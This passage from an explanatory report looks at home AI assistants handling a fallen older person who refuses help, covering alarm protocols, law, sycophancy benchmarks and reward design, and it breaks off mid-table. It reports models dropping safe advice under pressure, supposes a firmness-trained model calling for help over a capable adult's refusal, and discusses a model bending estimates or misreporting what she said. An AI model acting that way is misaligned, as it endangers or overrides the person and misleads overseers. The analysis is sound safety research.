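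A watch that dials the emergency services directly saves the minute or so that a monitoring centre would take. That minute matters little for someone who is talking, and an operator can prevent many unnecessary journeys. According to NHS England's *Technology enabled care referral guidance* (2024), the ten largest national alarm providers handle over 93% of alarm calls without passing them to the emergency services. NHS England's *Technology enabled care referral guidance presentation* (2024) reports an audit of 3,000 calls that alarm services did pass to an ambulance service in north-west England, in which crews took 32% of the people to hospital and saw and treated 45% without taking them there.

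If both figures held for the same service, about two alarm calls in 100 would end in hospital (7% × 32%). This is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different groups of providers and alarm calls include tests and accidental presses. Still, a device that dialled 999 after every alarm would mostly send ambulances to people who didn't need one.

Human operators, like machines, can make the mistake of accepting the first "okay". *Mr YZ* (Godfrey, 2025), a coroner's report, describes a 64-year-old man with Huntington's disease, a brain disorder that can slur speech and reduce insight. He pulled his alarm cord at 2.20 one morning in March 2024. His first words were unintelligible. He then indicated that he was OK and didn't need help, and the operator logged the call as accidental. He had an open ankle fracture and bled to death before 8 a.m.

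The operator was trained and had followed the protocol. Godfrey found that allowing more time, asking him to repeat those first words, or asking more open or specific questions might have revealed the injury. The company had his diagnosis on file, but TSA's *Response from The Telecare Services Association* (2025) acknowledges that this didn't prompt the operator to ask further open questions. The company changed its protocols after his death. An assistant could easily have a diagnosis in its profile and also fail to use it.

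#### What operators do when a caller declines help

Published protocols differ a good deal. Under AvantGuard's *Medical PERS/mPERS Basic Services*, an operator who hears that an alarm is false checks a second time. The operator also asks for the person's name and address after a false alarm, at most once a week. This is an administrative check, but a confused person might well fail it. An ambulance goes out in three situations:

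- The subscriber or an emergency contact asks for one.
- Neither the subscriber nor a contact answers.
- The subscriber wants non-emergency help and the operator can't reach anyone to provide it.

There is no rule for overriding a refusal, so the woman's "I'm fine" would probably end the call after the second check. If she asked for her neighbour and nobody answered, the operator would send the ambulance she was trying to avoid. She should know that before she responds. If the operator can't hear the caller at all, the company described in Medical Care Alert's *Monitoring Center* sends an ambulance at once.

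The British protocols, by contrast, lean towards overruling a refusal. TSA's guide has the motto "Never do nothing" and instructs call handlers to overrule a person when there is serious concern for their health, without mentioning capacity at that point. Camden allows staff to overrule a customer if either the risk is unreasonable or the customer can't form a rational judgement. The first ground would let them overrule a clear-headed adult because her choice is dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the Mental Capacity Act. A designer who copied either country's protocol would therefore also copy its rule about whose refusals count.

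Some centres already use software for the first conversation. Affiliated's *PERS Activation Dispositions, Full Clear Events & Operator Actions* (2022) lists the codes that Stella, an American company's voice agent, can record after an alarm, including "No Help Needed", "Help Needed" and "Operator Needed". None is for a person who needs help and refuses it. For now, the software should send any such case to a human operator, and dial the emergency services directly only when the person doesn't respond or the signs are too urgent for another conversation.

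### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

The best-known chatbot feature for alerting somebody else deals with self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 7 May, describes how it works:

1. An adult user chooses to turn the feature on and nominates one other adult.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role, and has a week to accept. Nothing is active until they do.
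3. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short email, text message or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no chat details or transcript.

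The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

Several parts of this would suit a home assistant, especially asking the contact's permission and warning the user first. But the woman on the floor can't wait for the review. An hour on the floor already counts as a long lie, and an hour is far too long to wait if she is having a stroke. Her neighbour won't see an email at two in the morning, and a notice without details would leave out what the neighbour most needs to know, that she is on the bedroom floor and can't get up. One contact also isn't enough if that person is asleep.

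The human reviewers would also have less evidence than in a chat about self-harm, where most of the evidence is in the conversation. The woman has said five words, so a reviewer would need to hear her voice or see the room, and many people would find that more intrusive than a stranger reading their messages.

Her refusal also has a different standing, because the American exception for suicidal people doesn't cover falls. OpenAI's announcement gives no results, so nobody outside the company can yet tell how often a notice brings help or does harm, even when it is used for its intended purpose.

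### What the law allows

No American, English or EU statute was written for an assistant that phones someone over a person's objection, and courts don't appear to have ruled on such a call. Existing rules give a fair idea of where the legal problems would be.

#### Entering and treating

The law of consent mainly limits what responders do once they arrive, because a phone call involves no physical contact. McNeilly and colleagues trace the American rule to a 1914 New York judgment, *Schloendorff*, under which every adult "of sound mind" decides what happens to their own body. The judgment makes an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious. American law then treats consent as implied, on the assumption that most people would want treatment. Implied consent does not cover someone who is awake, able to decide and refusing help.

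New York's Medicaid programme has alarm companies keep each client's advance written authorisation for responders to enter the home, give emergency treatment and take the client to hospital (eMedNY, *PERS Manual Policy Section*). This helps a crew that finds the client unconscious, but a client with capacity could presumably withdraw the permission when the crew arrives.

In England, the Mental Capacity Act protects people who act on a reasonable belief that someone lacks capacity, but not from liability for negligence. Medical law in the EU varies by country. The Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights that many but not all EU countries have ratified, allows necessary treatment immediately when an emergency makes it impossible to get consent.

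#### Passing on health information

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, applies to health plans, healthcare clearinghouses, providers that bill electronically, and contractors that handle patient data for any of them. It usually doesn't apply to a company that sells a speaker or watch directly to the woman, but it may apply to the same company if a hospital supplies the device to her as its patient.

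An organisation covered by HIPAA may give someone who can help the information needed to prevent a serious and imminent threat to a person's health or safety. It may also inform relatives involved in her care if she agrees or doesn't object, or if she is incapacitated and it judges that telling them is in her best interests. Companies outside HIPAA must still keep their own privacy promises, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, and some states, such as Washington, have separate laws on consumer health data.

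European law depends more directly on capacity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of health data unless a listed condition applies. One condition is explicit consent, which a person can withdraw at any time. Another is protecting someone's vital interests, but for health data this applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. If the woman can decide and says "don't tell anyone", she has withdrawn her consent, and the vital-interests condition doesn't apply. The United Kingdom kept the same rules after leaving the EU and added a safeguarding condition for adults at risk who can't protect themselves. Asking someone "Could you look in on her?" discloses less than a medical summary, though it still suggests that something is wrong.

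#### Who is liable

American ambulance crews can be sued for transporting a capable patient against her will or for missing a critical illness in one who couldn't decide, and McNeilly and colleagues warn that courts can judge the first as harshly as the second. At least one state has authorised crews to transport people against their will in specific situations and limited their liability for doing so. Such laws protect the crew, and nothing suggests that they also protect a company whose software called the ambulance.

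Whether a company is liable for failing to call depends largely on whether it had a duty to act. England and most American states impose no general duty to rescue a stranger, while France and Germany make it a crime to leave someone in danger when helping would be safe. Even without a general duty to rescue, a company that sells an emergency service has probably taken on a duty to its customers. Norfolk Police reason similarly that once they agree to check on someone, they must do it without delay. A company that markets a general chatbot has promised much less.

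Product liability may matter more. A revised EU directive, which applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable if a defect causes death or injury, even if it wasn't negligent. It is unclear whether the United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software that doesn't come inside a device, and American courts have not settled the question either. The EU's AI Act classes systems that triage emergency patients or prioritise emergency calls as high-risk, but it is uncertain whether that includes an assistant choosing whether to call a neighbour or an ambulance.

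These rules probably push companies towards calling too often. If someone dies on the floor because no one was called, the injury is clear and the claim is large. It is much harder to sue over an unwanted visit, or a bad night in an emergency department that did no lasting damage. A company that wants to limit its legal risk would therefore treat overriding a capable person's refusal as less serious than that person would.

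### After the responders arrive

Calling an ambulance doesn't always lead to a hospital stay. *Support and Assessment for Fall Emergency Referrals (SAFER 1)* (Snooks, Carter and colleagues, 2014) reports a UK trial of 779 people aged 65 and over, with a median age of 82 or 83, whom paramedics attended after a fall. The crews left 40% of them at home, and 31% had a hospital stay straight after the fall. The average call occupied an ambulance for 80 to 91 minutes. In 2009–10 prices, it cost the health service £225 if the person stayed at home and £246 if they didn't.

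In a trial, Snooks and colleagues tested software that helped paramedics decide whether to take a patient to hospital or leave them at home with a referral to a falls service. They randomised the paramedics rather than the patients.

| Outcome | With the software available | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Left at home | 42.0% | 36.7% |
| Referred to a falls service | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| Another emergency contact, or death, within a month | 34.6% | 29.1% |
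| Death within a month | 4.4% | 3.2% |

Only the difference in referrals was larger than chance would easily explain. The software may well have been harmless, but the trial is weak evidence of that because paramedics used it for only 54 of the 436 patients in its group. The trial also didn't compare people who stayed at home with similar people who went to hospital, so it can't show which was safer. It does show that about a third of older people who fall and get an ambulance have another emergency or die within a month.

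Gunson, Barley and colleagues (2025), in *Ambulance responses to older adults who have fallen*, reviewed nine studies, including this one. They conclude that care improves where crews have decision tools and can refer people to falls services, but that few crews use them. They have low confidence in the evidence on patient outcomes. In a larger British trial, two-thirds of patients in both groups had another emergency or died within six months. The review excluded one study as low quality. In that study, nearly half of the patients whom a protocol had recommended leaving at home were later admitted because of missed or misread assessments, and two of them died within 30 days. Excluding the study may have been right, but it makes leaving patients at home look safer overall.

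The averages may understate the woman's chance of going to hospital. In one reviewed study of older people with head injuries, frailty and living alone influenced paramedics more than the guidelines did. Crews also take more people to hospital at night, and at 2am many of the services that might have kept her at home are closed. For example, a specialist falls team in Northamptonshire reduced hospital journeys, but it worked from 7am to 5pm, and most of the remaining journeys happened overnight.

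#### The trouble with "lift assist"

Ambulance services often record a visit as a "lift assist" when the crew only helps someone up. In a suburban American system that Gunson and colleagues describe, crews took 77.8% of people with a recorded fall to hospital but only 6.5% of those with a lift assist. Much of that gap is probably justified, since people who only need lifting are less often hurt. But the label can discourage anyone from looking for an injury, a danger McNeilly and colleagues cite research on. An assistant should therefore report "a fall that nobody saw" and let the crew decide whether the person only needs help getting up.

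Responders can be too easily reassured even in person. In *Douglas Armstrong* (Lewis, 2024), a coroner describes an 88-year-old man who fell at home in December 2023 and broke his hip. Two responders from a care agency came and relied too heavily on his assurance that he was not hurt or in pain. The ambulance service did not send anyone after hearing their account, and a district nurse also missed the fracture. He reached hospital about 18 hours late and died there in January, although the coroner thought the delay unlikely to have caused his death.

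A physical check might have caught it. Camden Council's *Customer on the floor procedure* (2019) requires staff to call an ambulance if a person can't bear weight as usual, whatever they say about pain. The Hertfordshire pathway also recommends that relatives or carers watch a person for 24 hours after a fall, where possible. The woman has nobody to do that once the neighbour goes home, so the assistant would have to check on her repeatedly instead.

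## Training a model to handle refusals

When someone who may need emergency help says "I'm fine, don't call anyone", the assistant's language model has to account for both the possible danger and the person's possible right to refuse. Models often stop accounting for the danger because they tend to give up a correct position when the user objects, a fault known as sycophancy. Training can make a model firmer, but a model trained only to be firm will keep arguing with people who are able to decide for themselves, or call for help against their wishes.

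### What models do when a patient resists

For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient presses a chatbot to accept an unsafe belief. In 200 of them, the patient plays down symptoms that need medical care. One patient has had a sudden change that could be a warning sign of stroke, now feels "mostly normal again", and wants to wait for a routine appointment. The patient pushes harder in each of the next four turns, whatever the chatbot replies.

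Joy and Farhan ran the conversations on 20 models, with four different prompts each. Another model graded every reply as safe, ambiguous or in agreement with the unsafe belief. Two people checked its grades on 100 conversations and mostly agreed with them.

| Turn | What the patient does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the question | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
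| 3 | Says that friends and family would stay calm | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles and videos | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands a direct answer | 75.7% |

The models nearly always gave the safe answer at the start. In more than half of all conversations, they first abandoned it at the second turn, when the patient had said only "this happened to me before and I was fine". The drop in unsafe replies at the third turn is less encouraging than it looks, because 46.3% of replies at that turn were too vague to count as either safe or unsafe. Many of the unsafe replies warned the patient but then gave advice on how to wait.

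Models did worst when patients resisted care. They agreed with the patient at least once in 91.0% of those conversations, compared with 82.1% when patients wanted a medicine. Even the best model, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed at least once in 54.5% of the conversations about resisting care. The study left out most of the leading commercial models because of cost and access, so stronger models may do much better. The patients also followed a script that had them quote articles, which a woman on her bedroom floor is unlikely to do.

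Under the strict grading instructions, a reply counted as unsafe if it called the patient's belief "understandable as a conclusion". Some of the jump in unsafe replies at the second turn may therefore come from polite replies about the patient's experience. The benchmark also has a single correct stance for each case, and no category for a reply such as "This could be a stroke and I think waiting is dangerous, but it's your decision."

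That reply treats the patient's belief and decision differently. A model that gives way on the belief is sycophantic, but if the patient is able to decide, the model should accept the decision while remaining honest about the danger.

#### Pressure in the other direction

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to patients who want more care than they need. The model played an emergency doctor, and a simulated patient spent ten exchanges pressing it for a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral infection or opioids for a strained back. The model had the relevant guideline in its instructions. Each of 19 models had 75 of these conversations.

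Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini, never gave in, and Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. The patient's tactics made little difference, as fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and supposed studies each worked in 35% to 39% of conversations. The request mattered more, with models agreeing to 44.0% of requests for scans but only 27.2% of those for opioids. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but ordered the scan in 52% of conversations.

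A model that sends everyone to hospital could do well on the MedPRESS cases in which patients resist, but SycoEval-EM would reveal the problem. The doctor in SycoEval-EM is always right to hold firm, because patients aren't entitled to treatment they don't need. Neither benchmark includes a refusal that the model should accept, even though patients are entitled to refuse treatment they do need.

#### Why models give in

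In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) studied what makes models yield. Over 1.2 million trials, they asked five models 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim from the user. They varied who the user was, what evidence the user gave and when the claim came.

Models accepted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it as an objection to a correct answer. These rates are far below those in MedPRESS, probably because the user objected only once and the questions were about medical facts rather than whether to seek care. The odds that a model accepted the claim were 2.62 times as high for users who said they were physicians as for laypeople, and 1.23 times as high for those who said they were nurses. A retired nurse who misjudges her own head injury might therefore find a model slightly easier to persuade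 than a layperson would.

Models abandoned an answer they had already given in 8.69% of trials when the user objected without evidence, compared with 5.67% when the user cited several fake sources. Their written reasoning suggests why. When given fake sources, the models spent more of their reasoning on the user's claim rather than their own answer. They gave in about 77% of the time when more than 40% of their reasoning was about their own earlier answer. This is only a correlation, and a model that is already about to yield may write more about its doubts. The finding may still apply to refusals of help, because "I'm fine" is also an objection without evidence.

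Reminding models of the facts helped only a little. They gave in to 6.30% of objections when they had the verified answer throughout, compared with 7.80% when they did not.

### Why firmness alone is the wrong target

One remedy is to teach the model to maintain its advice when the user objects. Joy and Farhan tried a simple version, a prompt that told models to "ignore additional comments, opinions, or corrections" from the user. It cut unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies. But it would be a bad instruction for the woman on the floor, because she might say, "I didn't fall. I lay down because my back hurts," and the assistant would be told to ignore the correction it could use most.

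Training could entrench the same fault. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of conversations like those in MedPRESS and rewards it for never softening its advice. The patient is wrong in all of them, so the training wouldn't teach the model to recognize when a patient is right, or is wrong but entitled to choose. The model may learn to treat objections as something to overcome. When the woman explains that she knows about the bleeding risk and would rather stay at home, such a model would keep repeating the warning. If it could make phone calls, it might call for help anyway. Its developer would then have rewarded the behavior Draper and Sorell worry about, in which a robot wears people down.

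*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives some evidence that correcting one fault in a model can leave the opposite fault in place. The study scored 18 models on whether they gave people the help those people had asked for. Several models that almost never offered comfort to people who needed practical advice still offered solutions, at substantial rates, to people who wanted only to be heard. The highest rate of offering unwanted solutions was 41.9%, measured on only 35 scenarios. Offering someone an unwanted solution is much milder than calling them an unwanted ambulance, but both come from a similar misreading of what the person wants.

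Narrow training may also change more than the developer intended. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith discuss a rule to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic. They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person would come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises. A home assistant that learned the same lesson would call an ambulance to protect its maker rather than to help the person.

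The two models with perfect scores in Peng and colleagues' study were also instructed to show empathy, which suggests that a model can be firm without being cold. But the study did not measure how well the models communicated.

### An early system that learned from ethicists

In the mid-2000s, researchers first taught a machine when to accept a refusal. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx, a program for health workers whose patient had turned down a treatment. It advised them either to accept the refusal or to try again to change the patient's mind.

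The program described each case by how far each option satisfied or violated the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons gave it only four cases, all with answers that ethicists agreed were right. From these it worked out a general rule, which also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases possible on its scales. Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. This is close to soft paternalism.

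Their next system, EthEl, applied the method to older people and their medicines. An overseer, usually a doctor, entered when a dose was due, the most harm that missing it could do and the most good that taking it could do. The overseer also entered how many hours it would take for that harm to happen or that good to be lost. As the hours passed, the case for a reminder grew until it outweighed the case for leaving the person alone. If the person ignored the reminders, the same calculation determined when to notify the overseer. By 2010 the Andersons had EthEl running on Nao, a small humanoid robot that could bring the medicine and email the overseer.

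EthEl handled the timing of an override better than many current products do, because a refusal that threatened little harm led to at most another reminder. This worked because a doctor had specified the possible harm and the deadline in advance, which nobody can do for an unseen fall. EthEl also could not judge from a conversation whether the person refusing was able to decide. The Andersons relied on cases where ethicists agreed, so its training did not cover disputed cases.

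EthEl's great advantage was that anybody could read the rule it had learned. A language model can hold the conversation that EthEl couldn't, but whatever rule it has learned is spread over billions of numbers, so people can't read it in the same way.

### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published norms for their own models. Developers use such documents to guide training, so any guidance in them about people who refuse help can affect how a model responds.

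OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the most specific about contacting other people. A model may push back when a request seems bad for the user, while staying "respectful of the user's final decisions". It may offer advice about a difficult colleague but must never message the colleague on its own. It may act only within a scope agreed with the user, and must ask first if going further would help them. The scope can be part of a product's design, so a company could sell an assistant whose agreed job includes ringing a neighbour after a fall.

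OpenAI's ranking of instructions causes a problem when the woman then says no. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one. If her agreement from last March counts as her own instruction, a confused "don't call" tonight cancels it. If the company has built the agreement in as a developer's instruction, her refusal can't cancel it even when she is thinking clearly. Both results are the opposite of those under English law, where the outcome depends on whether she has capacity tonight.

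A model can disregard an instruction that it suspects is a mistake and ask the user to confirm it. This helps with a slip of the tongue, but a confused person may confirm the mistake. When two of OpenAI's highest-level principles conflict, the model should by default do nothing, which may mean a long lie for someone who can't get up. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) later added principles for users aged 13 to 17, but these adjust the model's behaviour to a user's age rather than to an adult's condition on a particular night.

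Anthropic relies more on judgement. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". This resembles the presumption of capacity, but it doesn't cover what to do when somebody rebuts that presumption. When life is at risk, Claude must always "refer users to relevant emergency services" or give basic safety information, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness*. A health chatbot could fully comply by giving the woman a phone number. The passage doesn't settle whether an assistant that can make calls should call for her.

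Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027. Human control is a sound priority, but several people may be trying to control this assistant. The woman says stop, her daughter has asked for a call after every fall, and the company has its own policy.

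None of these provisions covers how a model should treat an adult whose capacity is in doubt, so a company that builds a home assistant on one of these models will have to supply that guidance itself.

### Building the training data

Developers usually train a model's behaviour by first showing it examples of good replies and then rewarding it for better replies over worse ones. The second step may matter a great deal for handling refusals. Ariel and Laban tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of training. After the first step, the model offered comfort in place of practical help in 52.3% of cases that needed both. After a second step that used pairs of better and worse replies, the rate was 13.8%. Other models may respond differently.

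#### The same refusal in different circumstances

The most useful training examples would come in pairs that share a refusal but differ in one detail that changes the correct response. If the person says "I'm fine, don't call anyone" in both examples, the model can't get full reward by reacting to those words alone, so it has to use the detail that differs.

| What differs between the two halves | What should change in the assistant's response |
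|---|---|
| She explains the risk clearly, or insists that she is in bed | Whether it accepts the refusal |
| She slid onto a rug, or hit her head | What it warns her about, and how soon it checks again |
| She is polite, or swears at the assistant | Nothing |
| She has spoken slowly for years, or began to this evening | How likely it thinks an acute illness is |
| She gives no reason, or says she lay down to ease her back | Whether it still treats the event as a fall |

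The rows where little or nothing should change are as important as the first row. Without them, a model could learn that slow or angry people lack capacity, because most of the slow or angry people in a careless set of examples would lack it.

When the assistant accepts the refusal in one half of a training pair, the example reply should still state the danger truthfully. This teaches the model to accept the person's decision without conceding the facts. MedPRESS can't measure whether a model does this.

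#### Who should label them

If only paramedics chose the right answer for each dialogue, the model would learn their habits, including the fear of tribunals that Voss and colleagues heard about. In the focus groups about Louis, professional carers gave way to the user least, and older people were more inclined to let the user's wishes prevail. The labels should therefore come from paramedics, geriatricians, alarm operators, social workers, people who know capacity law, and older people who live alone. The older people should include some who have spent a long time on the floor after a fall and some who have been sent an ambulance they didn't want.

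Labellers should judge separately whether the person seems able to make this decision and how bad an unwanted visit would be compared with leaving someone without help. The first question is factual and the second is about values. If labellers only answer "Would you call?", nobody can tell which of the two they disagree about.

Suppose that older people on average rate the wrong of an unwanted visit from a neighbour at 10, and professionals rate it at 3, on the scale where an ambulance can avert a harm of 100. If the chance of an emergency is 25%, the earlier formula would have the assistant call the neighbour when the chance of incapacity is above 38% using the older people's value, or above 17% using the professionals'. A woman with a 25% chance of incapacity would therefore get a visit under the professionals' value but not under the older people's. Using the average value of 6.5 puts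 the threshold at 29%, so she would get no visit, as under the older people's value, and nobody would see that the two groups had disagreed.

The training data should preserve disagreement among labellers. Suppose 12 of 20 labellers would call the neighbour, six would accept the refusal and two would call an ambulance. The usual practice is to record "neighbour" and discard the rest, which trains the model to give a confident answer in a case that divided the labellers. Training it on the proportions (60%, 30% and 10%) lets it learn which cases are close, so that it can ask another question or bring in a human operator. The Andersons' program could not have done this because it learned only from agreed cases.

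### A reward that counts both errors

In one half of a pair, the woman answers "What could happen if nobody comes?" with "I could get worse in the night and nobody would know. I'd still sooner stay here." In the other half, she answers, "Nothing. I'm tucked up in bed," but the sensor shows that she is on the carpet. Suppose the chance that she lacks capacity is 7% after the first answer and 64% after the second, and the chance of an emergency is 25% in both cases.

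The table compares three ways to reward the assistant. User satisfaction is a hypothetical rating out of five that she gives just after the conversation. Harm averted measures only the harm that the help would prevent, regardless of her refusal. The third is the score from the earlier decision rule.

| Reward | Her answer | Accept the refusal | Call the neighbour | Call an ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
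| User satisfaction | Clear | **4.5** | 2 | 1 |
| User satisfaction | Confused | **4.5** | 2 | 1 |
| Harm averted | Clear | 0 | 17.5 | **25** |
| Harm averted | Confused | 0 | 17.5 | **25** |
| Both errors | Clear | **0** | −3.9 | −18.9 |
| Both errors | Confused | 0 | **8.9** | 6.8 |

Training on satisfaction ratings teaches the assistant to obey her every time, since she wants to be left alone whether or not she is confused. It would probably also teach the assistant to stop asking questions, because people dislike being questioned in the middle of the night. If ratings were collected the next morning instead, they would leave out anyone who had died or gone into hospital.

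A reward for preventing deaths or other harm teaches the assistant to call an ambulance every time, even when an emergency is very unlikely. At one chance in a thousand, calling the ambulance scores 0.1 and accepting the refusal scores 0, so the assistant would send a crew to almost every false alarm. It would also be rewarded for any trick that got around a refusal.

Mixing these two rewards doesn't solve the problem. Neither depends on whether the woman has the capacity to decide, so any fixed mixture scores each action the same in both cases and favours the same one. The model can learn to distinguish between the two women only if the reward depends on that capacity.

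#### Rewarding the decision rather than the luck

Even the right formula can mislead a model if training rewards it for how each simulated night turns out. Take the confused half of the pair, where calling the neighbour is the best action:

- In 16% of cases, she lacks capacity and is having an emergency, and the call scores 69.5.
- In 48%, she lacks capacity but nothing is seriously wrong, and the call scores −0.5.
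- In 36%, she was able to decide after all, and the call scores −5.5.

Calling scores 8.9 on average but loses points in 84% of cases, so a model trained on only a few such nights could easily learn not to call. The trainer should reward each action's average score given what the assistant could have known, not the result of a single night. Human labellers should also judge the dialogue without learning how it ended, since someone who knows that she died will find it hard to approve of leaving her alone.

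#### Putting a price on nagging

The model should also lose points for asking again. A second round of questions was worth about 2.2 points when the chance of incapacity was 64%, and about 0.1 when it was 7%. With a penalty of 0.5 points for each extra round, the assistant will ask the confused woman once more and leave the clear-headed one alone until the next planned check. Without a penalty, even a gain of 0.1 is a reason to keep asking. The 0.5 figure is a guess, and older people would be better placed than engineers to set it.

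#### Keeping the estimate honest

A model that gets rewarded for its actions may learn to bend its estimates to justify them. The trainer can reduce this by scoring the estimate separately, for example with the Brier score:

penalty = (estimated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the labellers or the scenario's writer decided that she lacks capacity, and 0 if they decided that she has it. If 64% of people who answer as she did lack capacity, an estimate of 64% has an average penalty of 0.23. An estimate of 100%, which would make a call look justified, has an average penalty of 0.36, and an estimate of 7%, which would please her, has one of about 0.56. The honest estimate of 64% therefore gets the lowest penalty, at least as long as the labels are right.

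### Will the training carry over?

No set of dialogues can include every refusal. A model trained on dialogues with women who have fallen may have to respond to a man who is short of breath and oddly cheerful, or to a teenager with low blood sugar. How well it responds depends on whether it has learned the reasons behind its training examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) examined a similar question in older Claude models, using Anthropic's test of fictional dilemmas in which models sometimes misbehaved. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score, but the model did no better on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model instead to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs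 that behave well also helped.

This suggests that a developer shouldn't rely only on dialogues with people lying on the floor. The model could also practise advising others: a paramedic whose patient wants to stay at home, a daughter who wants to switch on alerts without telling her mother, or an operator who has just heard "I'm OK" in slurred speech. In each answer, the model would explain why capacity matters and why an unwise choice can still be the person's own to make. The paired dialogues would still be useful for teaching details that general principles don't cover, such as how confused speech differs from a strong accent.

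The evidence is indirect because Kutasov and colleagues studied whether a model itself behaves badly, and a model may misjudge a concussion without misbehaving. Understanding why capacity matters won't help it recognise a brain bleed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using reasons to teach respect for refusals than for using them to teach medical judgement.

### Decisions to keep outside the model

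Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they accept fixed rules where errors are so serious that behaviour must be predictable, where judgement may not be robust enough, and where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Emergency calls meet all three conditions. MedPRESS shows how quickly a model's judgement can weaken under pressure, and an abusive relative could try to manipulate the assistant by telling it that the woman always talks like that. Policy should also be in ordinary code because, in the thermal-camera study, one sentence in a prompt eliminated most of a model's detections at home.

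The model should talk to the woman, explain the danger, and report what she said and how likely it thinks incapacity is. Code should handle the following:

- **Whom the assistant may contact and what it may disclose.** These come from her instruction, and nothing that anyone says tonight should add a new name to the list.
- **What happens when nobody answers.** A countdown must run out even if the model is slow, or has decided that she is probably asleep.
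- **The signs that lead straight to an ambulance.** If she can't stay awake, the code should place the call without waiting for the model to weigh anything.
- **The values in the decision rule,** including the requirement that incapacity be more likely than not before an override. The company should publish them and let her change some of them.
- **The number of times the assistant may ask again,** and when the next check is due.

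OpenAI similarly recommends that any model acting on a user's behalf have a structured record of which tools it may use, what it may spend and when its permission ends. The woman's instruction would fit such a record well. It would list her daughter and her neighbour as the people the model may call, and 1 March as the date its permission ends. OpenAI also warns that frequent requests for confirmation can train people to approve everything, much as monthly false alarms may train the woman to say "I'm fine".

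Fixed rules are only as reliable as the model's reports. If a woman who has fallen refuses help, and the model gives in and reports a sensible answer she never gave, the rules will leave her on the floor even though they work as designed. One safeguard is to store each estimate of the chance that she is incapacitated as soon as the model makes it. If the estimate then falls from 64% to 7%, the code can require the model to cite new evidence, such as a clear explanation from her or a successful attempt to stand. If she has only repeated her refusal, the code should keep the old estimate and connect her to a human operator.

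## Testing and auditing the assistant's judgments

A developer has to find out how often the assistant misjudges or misreports a refusal, first in tests and then in people's homes. This is harder to do in homes because once a refusal is accepted, nobody checks on the person.

### What triage tests have found

The best-known test of a health chatbot examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) described 30 medical situations twice each, once with measurements such as blood tests and once without. They made 16 versions of each of these 60 descriptions by varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as having no insurance. In each of the resulting 960 conversations, ChatGPT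 Health had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), without asking questions first.

It under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergencies (51.6%). It also over-triaged 64.8% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home, advising them to see a doctor or seek more urgent care.

The 64 emergencies came from only four case descriptions, each in 16 versions. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 conversations about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies. The woman's possible brain bleed is more like the asthma cases, because she still seems fairly well and the danger lies in what may happen over the next few hours.

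In borderline cases, a statement playing down the symptoms also raised how often ChatGPT Health shifted its recommendation, from 3.3% to 13.3% of the time.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company keeps updating the model, according to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors.

#### How much depends on the format

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models failed because they had to answer by picking a letter. The first version, from March 2026, concluded that they did. The researchers wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times each. Three of the models sent the patient to the emergency department no more than six times when they had to pick a letter, but all 25 times when they could answer in their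 own words.

The researchers have since narrowed that conclusion because the result changed when they ran the original 60 cases through six models. Two of the models also converted all the free-text answers into letters.

| How the patient writes | How the model answers | Answers in the acceptable range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
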